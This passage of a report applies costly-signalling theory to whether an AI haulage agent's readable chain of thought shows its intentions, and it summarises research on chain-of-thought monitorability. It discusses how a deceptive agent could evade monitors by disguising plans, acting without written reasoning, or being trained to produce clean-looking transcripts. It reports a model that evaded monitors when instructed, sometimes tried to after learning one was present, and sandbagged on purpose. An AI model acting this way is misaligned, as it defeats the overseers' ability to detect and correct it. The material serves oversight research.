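
Most real signals combine several of these costs. In Quek's example, a country builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Similarly, a haulier that retrains its agent in a readable form pays once for the computing, and also loses some bookings every month if the new model negotiates less well.

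The slower mode seems to be a pure installment cost only if the agent cannot leave it. Quek separates installments that the sender is bound to pay from those it might stop paying, and notes that the second kind may need a tied-hands cost to back them up. An agent can often leave a slow mode by changing a setting. Suppose the mode costs the haulier 0.3 a week. An honest agent pays 3 over a ten-week winter, while one that steals a load in the second week and disappears pays 0.6. These installments cost less for the agent the warehouse wants to keep out. A single payment of 3 at the start would at least cost both agents the same.

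CSET uses the same four categories. It lists sustained verification of AI systems under installment costs, public commitments to test models under tying hands, and investment in more interpretable models under reducible costs. In Quek's terms, that last placement is right only if recovering the money depends on the agent honouring its commitments. Suppose a readable model costs the haulier an extra 3 to train and later saves 2 because engineers find its faults sooner. The haulier saves the 2 whether or not its agent honours its bookings, so this is a sunk cost of 1. It would be a reducible cost if the 2 came from contracts that the warehouse renewed only for hauliers whose logs showed that they had honoured their bookings. CSET's definition requires only that the offset depend on the sender's actions, so savings from fixing bugs also count.

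### What human observers find convincing

Quek tested the four costs in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X recovered the full cost if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 to 6.

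| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk and tied-hands costs made the threat significantly more credible than no cost. Quek concludes that all four mechanisms can work when the cost is high, but his evidence for installment costs is weak. If the cost had no effect, a gap as large as that between 4.00 and 4.35 would still appear about 15% of the time. Among the installment comparisons, only the difference between low and high costs was statistically significant, and only narrowly.

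Low costs did not help in any of these three experiments. Scores fell slightly, but none of the drops was significant. Quek mentions a possible explanation from Fearon, who conjectured that a sender who makes a small payment may reveal that it was unwilling to make a larger one. With reducible costs, by contrast, scores rose clearly at each step.

The reducible-cost result is less impressive next to the other experiments. All four threats in the "no cost" column were free, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have mattered a good deal. The reducible threat rose from the lowest of these scores, 3.11, to 4.04 at low cost, still below the 4.45 for a tied-hands threat that cost nothing. The experiments support the claim that credibility rises with the size of a reducible cost, but they do not show that a small reducible cost is more convincing than a small cost of another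 kind.

These scores also measure what people believe, and the people were judging a threat of war rather than an offer to cooperate. People's beliefs about a signal can differ from what it is evidence of. In Quek's earlier experiments, from 2016, senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying it was evidence of resolve, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender paid. It would be worse for the warehouse if people trusted a signal that carried no information. A deceptive agent could use Quek's scores to choose the kind of cost that people find most convincing.

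### Costs that fall on a broken promise

Quek's country recovers its costs by going to war, but an agent that wants to reassure a partner needs a cost that it recovers by holding back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adapt the four mechanisms to reassurance. They imagine a country that is about to gain overwhelming power over its rivals through AI and wants to persuade a rival not to start a preventive war. A restrained country would gain nothing by using that power against the rival, while an aggressive one would gain $V$. War would cost either kind of country $c$.

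Sunk costs cannot separate the restrained country from the aggressive one. The restrained country will bear a sunk cost of up to $c$ to avoid the war, while the aggressive country will bear up to $V + c$, because peace also gives it the chance to attack later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive country therefore also deters the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The haulage game without detection has the same structure, since a deceptive agent wants trust more than a cooperative one does.

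With tied-hands or reducible costs, an aggressive country that would lose at least $V$ by using its power no longer has a reason to use it. But it still prefers peace to war, so it pools with the restrained country by making the same commitment, and both behave well. Patell and Guest find that a tied-hands cost can separate the two only if the aggressive country loses at least $c$ by leaving its power unused and the penalty for using it is at least $V + c$. Otherwise, the aggressive country would make the commitment rather than go to war. Reducible costs can also separate them only if the aggressive country dislikes leaving its power unused.

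To see the difference in the haulage game, suppose that nobody can make sense of the agent's logs. Trust is worth 10 to a cooperative agent and 15 to a deceptive one that cheats. Let a deceptive agent that honours the bargain after all earn 10, like anyone else. The warehouse could ask for one of two payments of 6:

| Payment of 6 | Deceptive agent cheats | Deceptive agent honours the bargain |
|---|---|---|
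| Sunk | 9 | 4 |
| Deposit, returned if it honours the bargain | 9 | 10 |

The deposit makes honesty the better choice, and a cooperative agent gets its money back, but the warehouse still doesn't know what the agent wants. If a more valuable load came along and cheating paid 20, a deceptive agent would give up the deposit and take the load. The deposit also works only if somebody notices the theft. If the warehouse could prove only half of all thefts, the deposit would have to be more than 10 to have the same effect.

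So a contingent cost can justify trusting an agent with a particular load without being evidence of cooperative intent. For many purposes, that may be all the warehouse needs. The lack of such evidence matters when the observer plans to rely on the agent in situations the deposit does not cover.

Patell and Guest raise two problems that affect software agents as well as states. First, a sender may become so powerful that a penalty that looks large today means little to it later. Damage to its reputation, for instance, matters less once it no longer needs partners. As a partial answer, they discuss escrow, in which the sender hands over assets in advance and forfeits them if it breaks the commitment. Second, the sender's intentions can change after it has sent the signal. If the haulier replaces its model overnight, what it spent making the old model readable is poor evidence about the new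 one. A deposit would still give the haulier a reason to control whatever model it runs.

Giving up a capability can also reassure a partner by removing the opportunity to cheat. Patell and Guest call such commitments "foreclosure guarantees". A haulage agent that could release a load only through a program the warehouse had checked could not divert it secretly, whatever its aims. The sacrifice reassures the warehouse because of what the agent can no longer do, regardless of how much the agent loses by it. But the warehouse would have to verify that the limit is real and that no unrestricted agent is working alongside it. Patell and Guest also warn that a restricted AI system might help build a successor without the restriction.

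### Whether an honest signal has to be costly

Biologists have argued for decades over whether costs keep animal signals honest. Amotz Zahavi's *Mate Selection* (1975) proposed what became known as the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's tail is good evidence of the peacock's quality because it is a burden. Alan Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) gave the idea a mathematical form and persuaded many biologists. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) summarises the principle as the claim that low-quality individuals cannot mimic high-quality ones at low cost.

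That summary describes the cost a mimic would bear, which can differ from the cost an honest signaller bears. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom made this objection in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001). They constructed equilibria in Grafen's game in which honest signals cost nothing and signallers stay honest because they would do worse by deviating. Penn and Számadó, in *The Handicap Principle* (2020), reject Zahavi's principle altogether. They argue that signals are reliable because signallers of different quality face different trade-offs, not because signals are wasteful.

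The haulage game favours the critics. Take the inspection that catches half of the deceptive agents, but suppose that being readable costs nothing at all, so $k = 0$. A cooperative agent then expects 9.4 from opening itself to inspection, and a deceptive one expects

$$0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 20 = -2.5.$$

The types separate although the honest agent has sacrificed no capability. A capability cost of 3 would only take 3 from each.

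A capability cost can still help when the inspection is slightly too weak to deter deceptive agents by itself. If the inspection catches only 40% of them and $k = 0$, a deceptive agent gains 1 by imitating. With $k = 3$ it would lose 2, so it does not imitate. This cost can provide the missing deterrence when the detection rate is between about 34% and 43%. Above that range the cost is wasted, and below it a larger cost is needed, which may drive out the cooperative agents.

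An observer who accepts the critics' argument needs to know what cheating would cost, but when separation works, no deceptive agent imitates the honest ones, so none incurs that cost. The warehouse can count the minutes that an honest haulier loses to the slow mode, but it cannot observe what a dishonest one would have lost. It has to estimate that loss by testing the inspection on agents that are known to be deceptive and are trying to hide it.

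### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals need no penalty because an impostor cannot produce them. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper call a signal an "index" if its strength depends physically on the quality it indicates. For example, a tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves a mark that a smaller tiger cannot match. This use of the word only partly overlaps with Spence's, because a tiger can choose whether to scratch the tree but not how tall it is.

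An AI agent's activations look more like an index than its written reasoning does, because the model computes its answer through its activations but can write text that leaves out what drove the answer. The observer still has to interpret the activations correctly. The observer also needs an index of intent, whereas the tiger's mark shows only the tiger's size. An agent's internals might show beyond doubt that it could plan a theft without showing whether it would.

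The economist Robert Frank's account of moral emotions, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), is closer to what the warehouse needs. A person who would feel guilty about cheating may stay honest even when nobody is watching. If others can recognise that disposition from signs that are hard to produce at will, they can choose such people as partners. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, connect Frank's argument to a model of apology, but they doubt that guilt is impossible to fake because, unlike some emotions, it has no standard facial expression or posture.

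In their model, players repeatedly face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 2 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns nothing. Players sometimes defect by accident. "Guilt-prone" players apologise when this happens, forgive others who apologise, and go back to cooperating. "Fakers" always defect and then apologise, hoping their partner will cooperate again so they can exploit it once more. A faker's apology convinces its partner with probability $p$. Apologising has a cost, which the model allows to be higher for fakers.

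The same cost can deter a faker but not an honest player, because the honest player gains a long period of cooperation and the faker gains one round of exploitation. For a rough calculation from these payoffs, suppose that each round leads to another with probability 0.95 and that there are no further accidents. After a successful apology, an honest player can expect about 19 more rounds at 2 instead of 1, a gain of 19. A faker gains 2 in the next round if there is one and if its partner believes the apology, which happens with probability $p$, so its expected gain is $1.9p$.

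The harder an apology is to fake, the less it has to cost to deter fakers. If fakers always succeed, it has to cost more than 1.9. If they succeed a quarter of the time, about 0.5 is enough, and if they hardly ever succeed, it can cost almost nothing.

How well a cost can deter fakers while leaving honest players better off depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. If each round has only a 50% chance of leading to another, an honest player and a faker who always succeeds both gain 1 from an apology, so no cost can deter the faker and still leave the honest player better off. Rosenstock and O'Connor likewise find that guilty apology evolves more easily when interactions are long, apologies have a low or moderate cost, and guilt is hard to fake.

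So a warehouse that knows a haulier's record is hard to stage needs little else from it. If the record is easy to stage, the warehouse needs to impose a cost on the haulier, which works best when the haulier expects to return many times. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also treats fakeability and cost as separate properties of a signal, and it describes a danger in relying on cost. Companies may be unable to afford an expensive signal and still compete, in which case the honest ones either stop sending it or go out of business.

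Whether an apology works also depends on how the receiver responds. Guilt-prone players do well partly because they forgive one another, and Rosenstock and O'Connor leave open how the habits of apologising and forgiving became linked. In their model, a population of unconditional defectors is always stable, even when a population of guilt-prone players would be better off. Likewise, an agent that opens its records gains nothing from the signal being hard to fake if its partners never look at them.

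### Costly signals without hidden types

Abolhasani and colleagues show that costly signals can persist in a population even if they reveal nothing about a hidden type. They simulate 1,800 agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent sends one of 100 signals, sees its partner's signal, and then cooperates or defects according to an inherited rule. The signals have no fixed meaning. Each signal has its own cost, between 0 and 0.5, and that cost is the same for every agent. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and mutations occasionally change an agent's signal or rule.

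These costs are too small to deter imitators, because in the simulation's Prisoner's Dilemma an agent's payoff is at least 3 higher if its partner cooperates instead of defecting. Costly signals still spread, and how common a signal became depended less on its cost than on its net payoff, which depended on how much cooperation it drew from others.

The outcome depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a signal that attracted cooperation also attracted exploiters, so agents kept moving to new signals. Cooperation survived, but the most common outcome was for one agent to cooperate and the other to defect. The Snowdrift game, where cooperating alone is better than mutual defection, gave a similar result. In the Stag Hunt, where each agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator, nearly all agents came to cooperate, and the population settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals.

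When the researchers placed agents on a 40-by-40 grid where they played only with their neighbours, cooperation rose substantially in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. Local groups could keep a shared response to a signal for longer before exploiters broke it down. The dominant signals changed less often than in the mixed population, though some survived mainly because successful neighbourhoods happened to use them.

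The simulation is much simpler than a market of negotiating agents and has no inspection, but it suggests caution about a custom of costly openness. If warehouses reward hauliers for running in a slow mode, the mode can spread because of the reward alone. Its popularity and cost would then be poor evidence that the hauliers using it are honest. Even if the slow mode worked well for a warehouse last year, exploiters might have adopted it since.

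### When imitation becomes cheaper

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* uses recommendation letters to show why honest senders lose when AI reduces a sunk cost. A professor's students are equally likely to be strong or typical. Writing a weak letter takes no effort, while the effort of writing a strong one lowers the professor's payoff by 4. The professor values a job for a strong student at 10 and for a typical student at 6. An employer who reads the letter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one.

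If the employer hired everyone with a strong letter, the professor would write one for every student, because even a typical student's job is worth more than 4. The employer would then lose money on average and stop hiring. In the equilibrium where letters have some effect, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two-thirds of the strong letters are then about strong students, which leaves the employer indifferent:

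$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 0.$$

The professor must also be indifferent between writing and not writing a strong letter for a typical student. If $h$ is the chance that the employer acts on the letter, this requires $6h = 4$, so $h = 2/3$. The professor earns $10 \times 2/3 - 4 = 8/3$ from each strong student and nothing from typical ones, an average of $4/3$ per student.

When the AI assistant cuts the effort of writing a strong letter to 1, the professor still inflates half of the typical students' letters, but $6h = 1$ gives $h = 1/6$. The professor's average payoff falls from $4/3$ to $1/3$, even though each letter takes a quarter as much effort. The employer expects to gain nothing from hiring in either case.

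The professor would benefit if strong letters took more effort. For costs up to 6, the professor's average payoff in this equilibrium is a third of the cost. At a cost of 6, the professor no longer gains by writing a strong letter for a typical student, so the employer can trust every strong letter and the professor's average payoff is 2. Any effort beyond that is wasted.

Effort can separate strong students from typical ones here because the professor values a strong student's job more than a typical student's. The haulage game has the opposite ordering.

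A contingent cost would serve the professor better than extra effort. Suppose the letter still costs 1, but the professor loses 5 in reputation whenever an employer hires a typical student because of it. A strong letter for a typical student then brings $6 - 5 - 1 = 0$, so the professor has no reason to write one, and the employer can hire everyone who has a strong letter. The professor earns 9 from each strong student, or 4.5 on average, and never incurs the penalty. This works only if the employer finds out how good the student was and makes sure that the professor's reputation suffers if the letter was misleading. Similarly, a haulier could accept liability for any log that proves misleading, which would cost an honest firm much less than making all its logs slow to produce.

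## Pricing and testing readable reasoning

The haulage game used invented numbers: a capability cost $k$ of 3, a detection rate $d$ of 0.5, a false-alarm rate $f$ of 0.02 and a concealment cost $m$ of 0 or 2. Researchers have measured something close to each of these for agents that keep their chain of thought open, though mostly on mathematics, coding and question answering rather than negotiation.

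### Measuring what a reader can learn

The broadest measurements come from a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company behind it describes in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A second model, the monitor, reads a record of what the tested model did and answers a question about it. The researchers then check that answer against what they know to be true. They built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

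- In an intervention evaluation, they change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model's answer.
- In a process evaluation, they choose a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs particular theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, they measure something about the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

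The warehouse's question is closest to the outcome-property kind, since it wants to know whether the haulier's agent is going to break the bargain.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a number called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. If a positive case is a deceptive agent, this becomes

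$$\text{g-mean}^2 = d(1-f).$$

A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25, so a monitor that scores near that level may be no better than chance. An observer also needs to know both $d$ and $f$, because monitors with the same score can lead to different outcomes in the haulage game. A score of 0.49 could come from $d=0.5$ and $f=0.02$, which separates the two types, or from $d=0.7$ and $f=0.3$, in which case a cooperative agent expects to lose 2 by opening its reasoning and so keeps it closed.

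Another problem is that these evaluations count acts of misbehaviour, whereas $d$ is about agents. An agent that behaves well whenever someone inspects it, like the coding assistant that Kovařík and colleagues describe, gives the monitor nothing to find. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a further problem with intervention evaluations. A hint caused an answer only if the model would have answered differently without it, but a single run shows only one of the two cases.

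### What open reasoning costs the agent

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought anyway, so showing it to someone takes no extra computing. The agent gives up some capability when it writes more than the job requires. OpenAI studied this tradeoff by training a family of models that varied by a factor of about 100 in pretraining compute, the computing used for initial training on large amounts of data. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well on science, mathematics and programming problems.

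A developer that planned to run a large model at low effort could often run a smaller model at higher effort instead. The smaller model would do about as well and its reasoning would be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" both for the extra compute and for the small loss in capability compared with using the same extra compute on the large model.

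As an invented example, suppose the large model uses 10 units of compute per token (a word or piece of a word) and answers well after 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. The smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 10,000 tokens to do as well, so it uses 20,000 units, twice as much. With 20,000 units, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and perhaps scored a point or two higher. Either the extra 10,000 units or the missing points could be used as $k$ in the game, but including both would count the same loss twice.

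OpenAI gives no general figure for the size of the tax that the haulier could apply to its own agent. Its chart marks compute multipliers for a few example switches, and its text describes the capability loss only as slight and the gain in monitorability only as large. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend. The company also left out how long an answer takes to finish, which is most of the tax for the haulier.

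Older work found a much larger penalty for readable reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. It became accurate, but people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and made more mistakes, and late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible. The researchers then alternated between training a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution was correct and training a larger "prover" model to convince the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing it of correct solutions in a helpful role and incorrect ones in a sneaky role.

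The helpful solutions ended up as easy for people to check as the original model's, and they were correct more often. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the readable prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee largely removed the loss of accuracy that comes with making solutions easy to check. They used one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into an easily checked form with the same answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3%. They suspect the older method did badly partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. They did not test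 whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator is poor value for the warehouse, however little it costs. It writes after the solver has settled on an answer, so its text helps a reader check the answer but gives little evidence of why the solver chose it. The 2024 work has the same limitation, since it defines legibility as being able to verify a solution, whatever reasoning produced it. That is enough for checking the arithmetic in a quotation, but to learn what the haulier's agent intends, the warehouse needs to see the text that the translator removes.

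### Why readable reasoning may cost a deceptive agent more

So far $k$ is the same for both types. The best reason to think that open reasoning burdens a deceptive agent more is how current models compute. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought.

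Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. Suppose the haulier's agent wants to divert a load, forge paperwork for two depots and time everything between deliveries. If working that out takes long reasoning, it has to do one of the following:

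- write the plan down, and run the risk $d$ that the warehouse sees it;
- disguise the plan, and pay $m$;
- give up the plan for something simpler, and earn less than the 15 it hoped for.

The single-crossing condition holds here because a cooperative agent can leave its real plan in the text and so faces none of these costs.

Korbak and colleagues caution that even on a hard task, the visible text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, or its words might have taken on meanings that people cannot decode. They also distinguish the necessity of writing reasoning down from the propensity to do it. Much of what monitors catch today may come from propensity, which a model could lose if its training favoured shorter reasoning or if it learned that someone was reading.

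The argument fails altogether for harmful plans that need little reasoning. An agent with authority to release goods needs only one instruction to release them to the wrong lorry. Suppose this cruder theft is worth 12 to a deceptive agent instead of 15. The transcript contains nothing incriminating, so the inspection flags the agent no more often than an honest one, and it expects

$$0.98 \times 12 - 0.02 \times 20 - 3 \approx 8.4.$$

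A cooperative agent expects 6.4. The warehouse can rely on the necessity argument only if the plans an agent can carry out without writing out its reasoning are worth little. The warehouse partly controls how much those plans are worth by choosing what it lets the agent do.

The range of plans a model can form without written reasoning is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute of mathematics without any written reasoning. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could solve problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve in one pass what its predecessor had to write out gives up more speed if it agrees to write anyway, so $k$ may rise for cooperative agents too.

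New architectures could weaken the argument further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read their models' reasoning. An observer who relies on necessary reasoning should therefore find out which architecture the agent uses.

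### How often reading the reasoning exposes misbehaviour

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested in 2025, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The advantage grew as the monitors reasoned for longer. Still, the detection rate varies widely with the kind of misbehaviour.

The 20 admissions among 41 agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company give a $d$ of about 0.49. These agents had no particular reason to keep admissions out of their reasoning. A counterpart who saw only the messages could not have caught any of the 41 without already knowing the private information.

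Monitors catch some kinds of misbehaviour much more easily than others. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system and said nothing about monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose at a coding benchmark, the first layer of its production monitoring system caught fewer than half the cases, even though Astra had not been told to hide what it was doing. On multiple-choice questions the same layer caught almost none, for Astra or for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor designed to look for deliberate underperformance caught nearly all of it in Sol's reasoning. Deliberately bad work is harder to recognise than an attack because it looks much like honest failure unless the reasoning reveals the intent and the monitor has been told to look for it.

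The warehouse should therefore expect a high $d$ for a diverted load and a low $d$ for an agent that quietly bargains in bad faith. It should also ask for a record of the agent's actions, because in OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see actions detected far more sabotage than monitors that saw only the chain of thought.

False alarms get less attention in these results. OpenAI's best detection rates in the sabotage tests came from monitors set up to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so those rates cannot be used in the haulage game alongside a false-alarm rate of 2%. According to the company's notes on a coding evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning sometimes caused false alarms because it contained shortcuts that the model tried and then reversed. A cooperative haulier's agent could be flagged for the same reason if it wrote that it could book one dock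 twice and then decided not to.

Small error rates also add up when the warehouse reads a whole negotiation. Suppose each message from a cooperative agent has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm ends the deal. Over 14 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, which is above the rate of about 23% at which cooperative agents in the first example stop accepting inspection. The warehouse would have to look for a pattern across messages, or have a second reader check each alarm before acting on it.

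The observer could also ask questions. OpenAI found that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning behind a model's reply to a follow-up question, such as whether it had made real use of a hint. Reading only the reply helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that the observer can raise $d$ in doubtful cases without requiring longer reasoning in every case.

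### Text that is easy to follow but incomplete

A clear transcript may leave out something important without the reader noticing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats clarity and completeness as separate properties, called "legibility" and "coverage". Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the chain of thought, which is narrower than the sense used in this report. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same final output.

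A language model scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. It gets 0 for legibility if it is gibberish or in a different language from the user's question, and 0 for coverage if it contains none of the necessary steps. The researchers score only reasoning from hard problems that the tested model solved, because on an easy problem the model may have written the text to justify an answer it had already computed.

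To check the scoring, they damaged good chains of thought in various ways. Encoding the text made the legibility score collapse. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score, but the legibility score often stayed high because the remaining sentences were as clear as before. A reader who judged by clarity alone would not have noticed the loss.

Five models from 2025 scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. But in some answers from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the reasoning never mentioned or supported the final solution.

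The coverage score measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the text. A convincing derivation would score equally well if it had played no part in the model's decision, so even a perfect score would not show that the text contains the reasoning the model used. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a measure of how monitorable models are by default, and say that models that try to evade monitoring need separate tests.

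Astra provides an example of the problem. In one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, OpenAI made a change that shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. The equivalent for the haulier would be an agent that wrote a careful page about fuel prices when it had raised its quote because the warehouse sounded desperate.

### How well models control what they write

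Concealment is easy if a model can choose what its chain of thought reveals while still doing its task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No leading model followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't correct the failure. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

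At the time this looked like good news about $m$, and the trends were also fairly encouraging. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut control by more than a factor of ten.

Astra, released half a year later, has undone much of that reassurance. On the day of its release, 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in earlier models. OpenAI doesn't yet know why, although it is quite confident that the architecture is not responsible. It found that this control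 rose together with the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

Ordinary monitorability fell mostly because Astra writes less, and its shorter reasoning more often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed, though not in every evaluation.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape detection when told to, and in some cases tried to after merely learning that a monitor was present. But a monitor with the full record always detected hidden tasks that were hard enough to require written reasoning, so this ability seems to be limited in the way the necessity argument implies.

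OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol does. In the haulage game, better-behaved models raise the share of cooperative agents above 70%, while better control of the chain of thought lowers $d$ for the remaining deceptive ones. An observer might therefore reasonably trust Astra more than Sol, but learn less from reading Astra's reasoning than from reading Sol's.

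These percentages do not measure $m$, because writing in lowercase while solving a physics problem is a different task from planning a theft without mentioning it in the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relation between control and monitorability depends on the choice of instruction and monitoring test. A high score suggests that concealment may be possible, but does not measure its cost to the agent.

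An agent also seems able to make its reasoning harder to monitor, but not easier. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable, detection did not improve. If that holds generally, a cooperative agent cannot become more legible just by trying, and has to offer something else, such as longer reasoning or a different model.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

Rewarding a model for readable reasoning makes it hard to monitor if that reward conflicts with the reward for its task, although this takes a lot of training pressure. Suppose the haulier's developer rewards its agent for profitable deals and penalises it whenever an automated grader finds talk of bluffing in its chain of thought. Bluffing is profitable, so the agent gets the most reward by continuing to bluff and writing about something else. The two rewards conflict because any accurate account of the bluffing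 would be penalised.

Other rewards on the text do little harm. For example, an agent that must write in capital letters can still describe its bluff. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even help, since better steps also produce better deals. The test for a training reward is therefore whether the agent could also earn it by honestly describing the strategy that works.

This helps explain why reinforcement learning has mixed effects. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed, and neither run directly rewarded the reasoning text. But training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty may lead a model to skip important steps, and that training the final output to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

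Training for appearance makes clean transcripts common among deceptive agents, so a clean transcript becomes weaker evidence of cooperation. At $d=0.5$ and $f=0.02$, a pass raises the probability that an agent is cooperative from 70% to 82%. Suppose that after such training, 99% of cooperative agents and 95% of deceptive ones pass. More agents pass, so anyone tracking the pass rate would think the agents had improved, but a pass now raises the probability only to about 71%, below the 75% the warehouse needs.

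Kirchner and colleagues saw a version of this in mathematics when they rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier. Against some verifiers, the provers' solutions scored well even though fewer than one in five were correct. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size needed several rounds of training on deceptive examples before it could resist such solutions.

Voluntary legibility creates some of this pressure by itself. If the haulier loses a contract whenever its agent writes something unflattering, it has a commercial reason to train the agent to sound better. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern about showing chains of thought to users, and so recommend neither showing nor hiding them. For the transcripts to remain good evidence, the haulier has to accept some embarrassing ones, and the warehouse has to avoid punishing every unflattering thought. That tolerance is part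 of $k$, even though it isn't a compute expense.

OpenAI's practice is to avoid applying training pressure directly to the chain of thought by keeping it away from the automated graders that set rewards. However, graders read the chain of thought by accident during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that the accident did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI is also fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra.

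A warehouse cannot tell from a transcript whether the developer followed such a rule, so it has to trust the developer's claims about training or rely on an outside audit of them.

### Which estimates an observer can rely on

The capability cost $k$ is partly known. The haulier can time its own agent and count the lost bookings, and OpenAI's results suggest that the loss in quality need not be large. The haulier still has to guess how much it loses by exposing its bargaining position.

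The detection rate $d$ is known for particular models and kinds of misbehaviour, mostly when the model has no reason to hide. It can change sharply between models, so a figure for Sol is not a safe estimate for Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning adds to detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finds that none of the three reports all four. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations, so outsiders can repeat some of the tests.

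For a negotiation like the haulier's, the false-alarm rate $f$ is also a guess, but it is the easiest one to replace with a measurement. The warehouse can run the inspection on agents it has good reason to believe are honest and count how many it flags.

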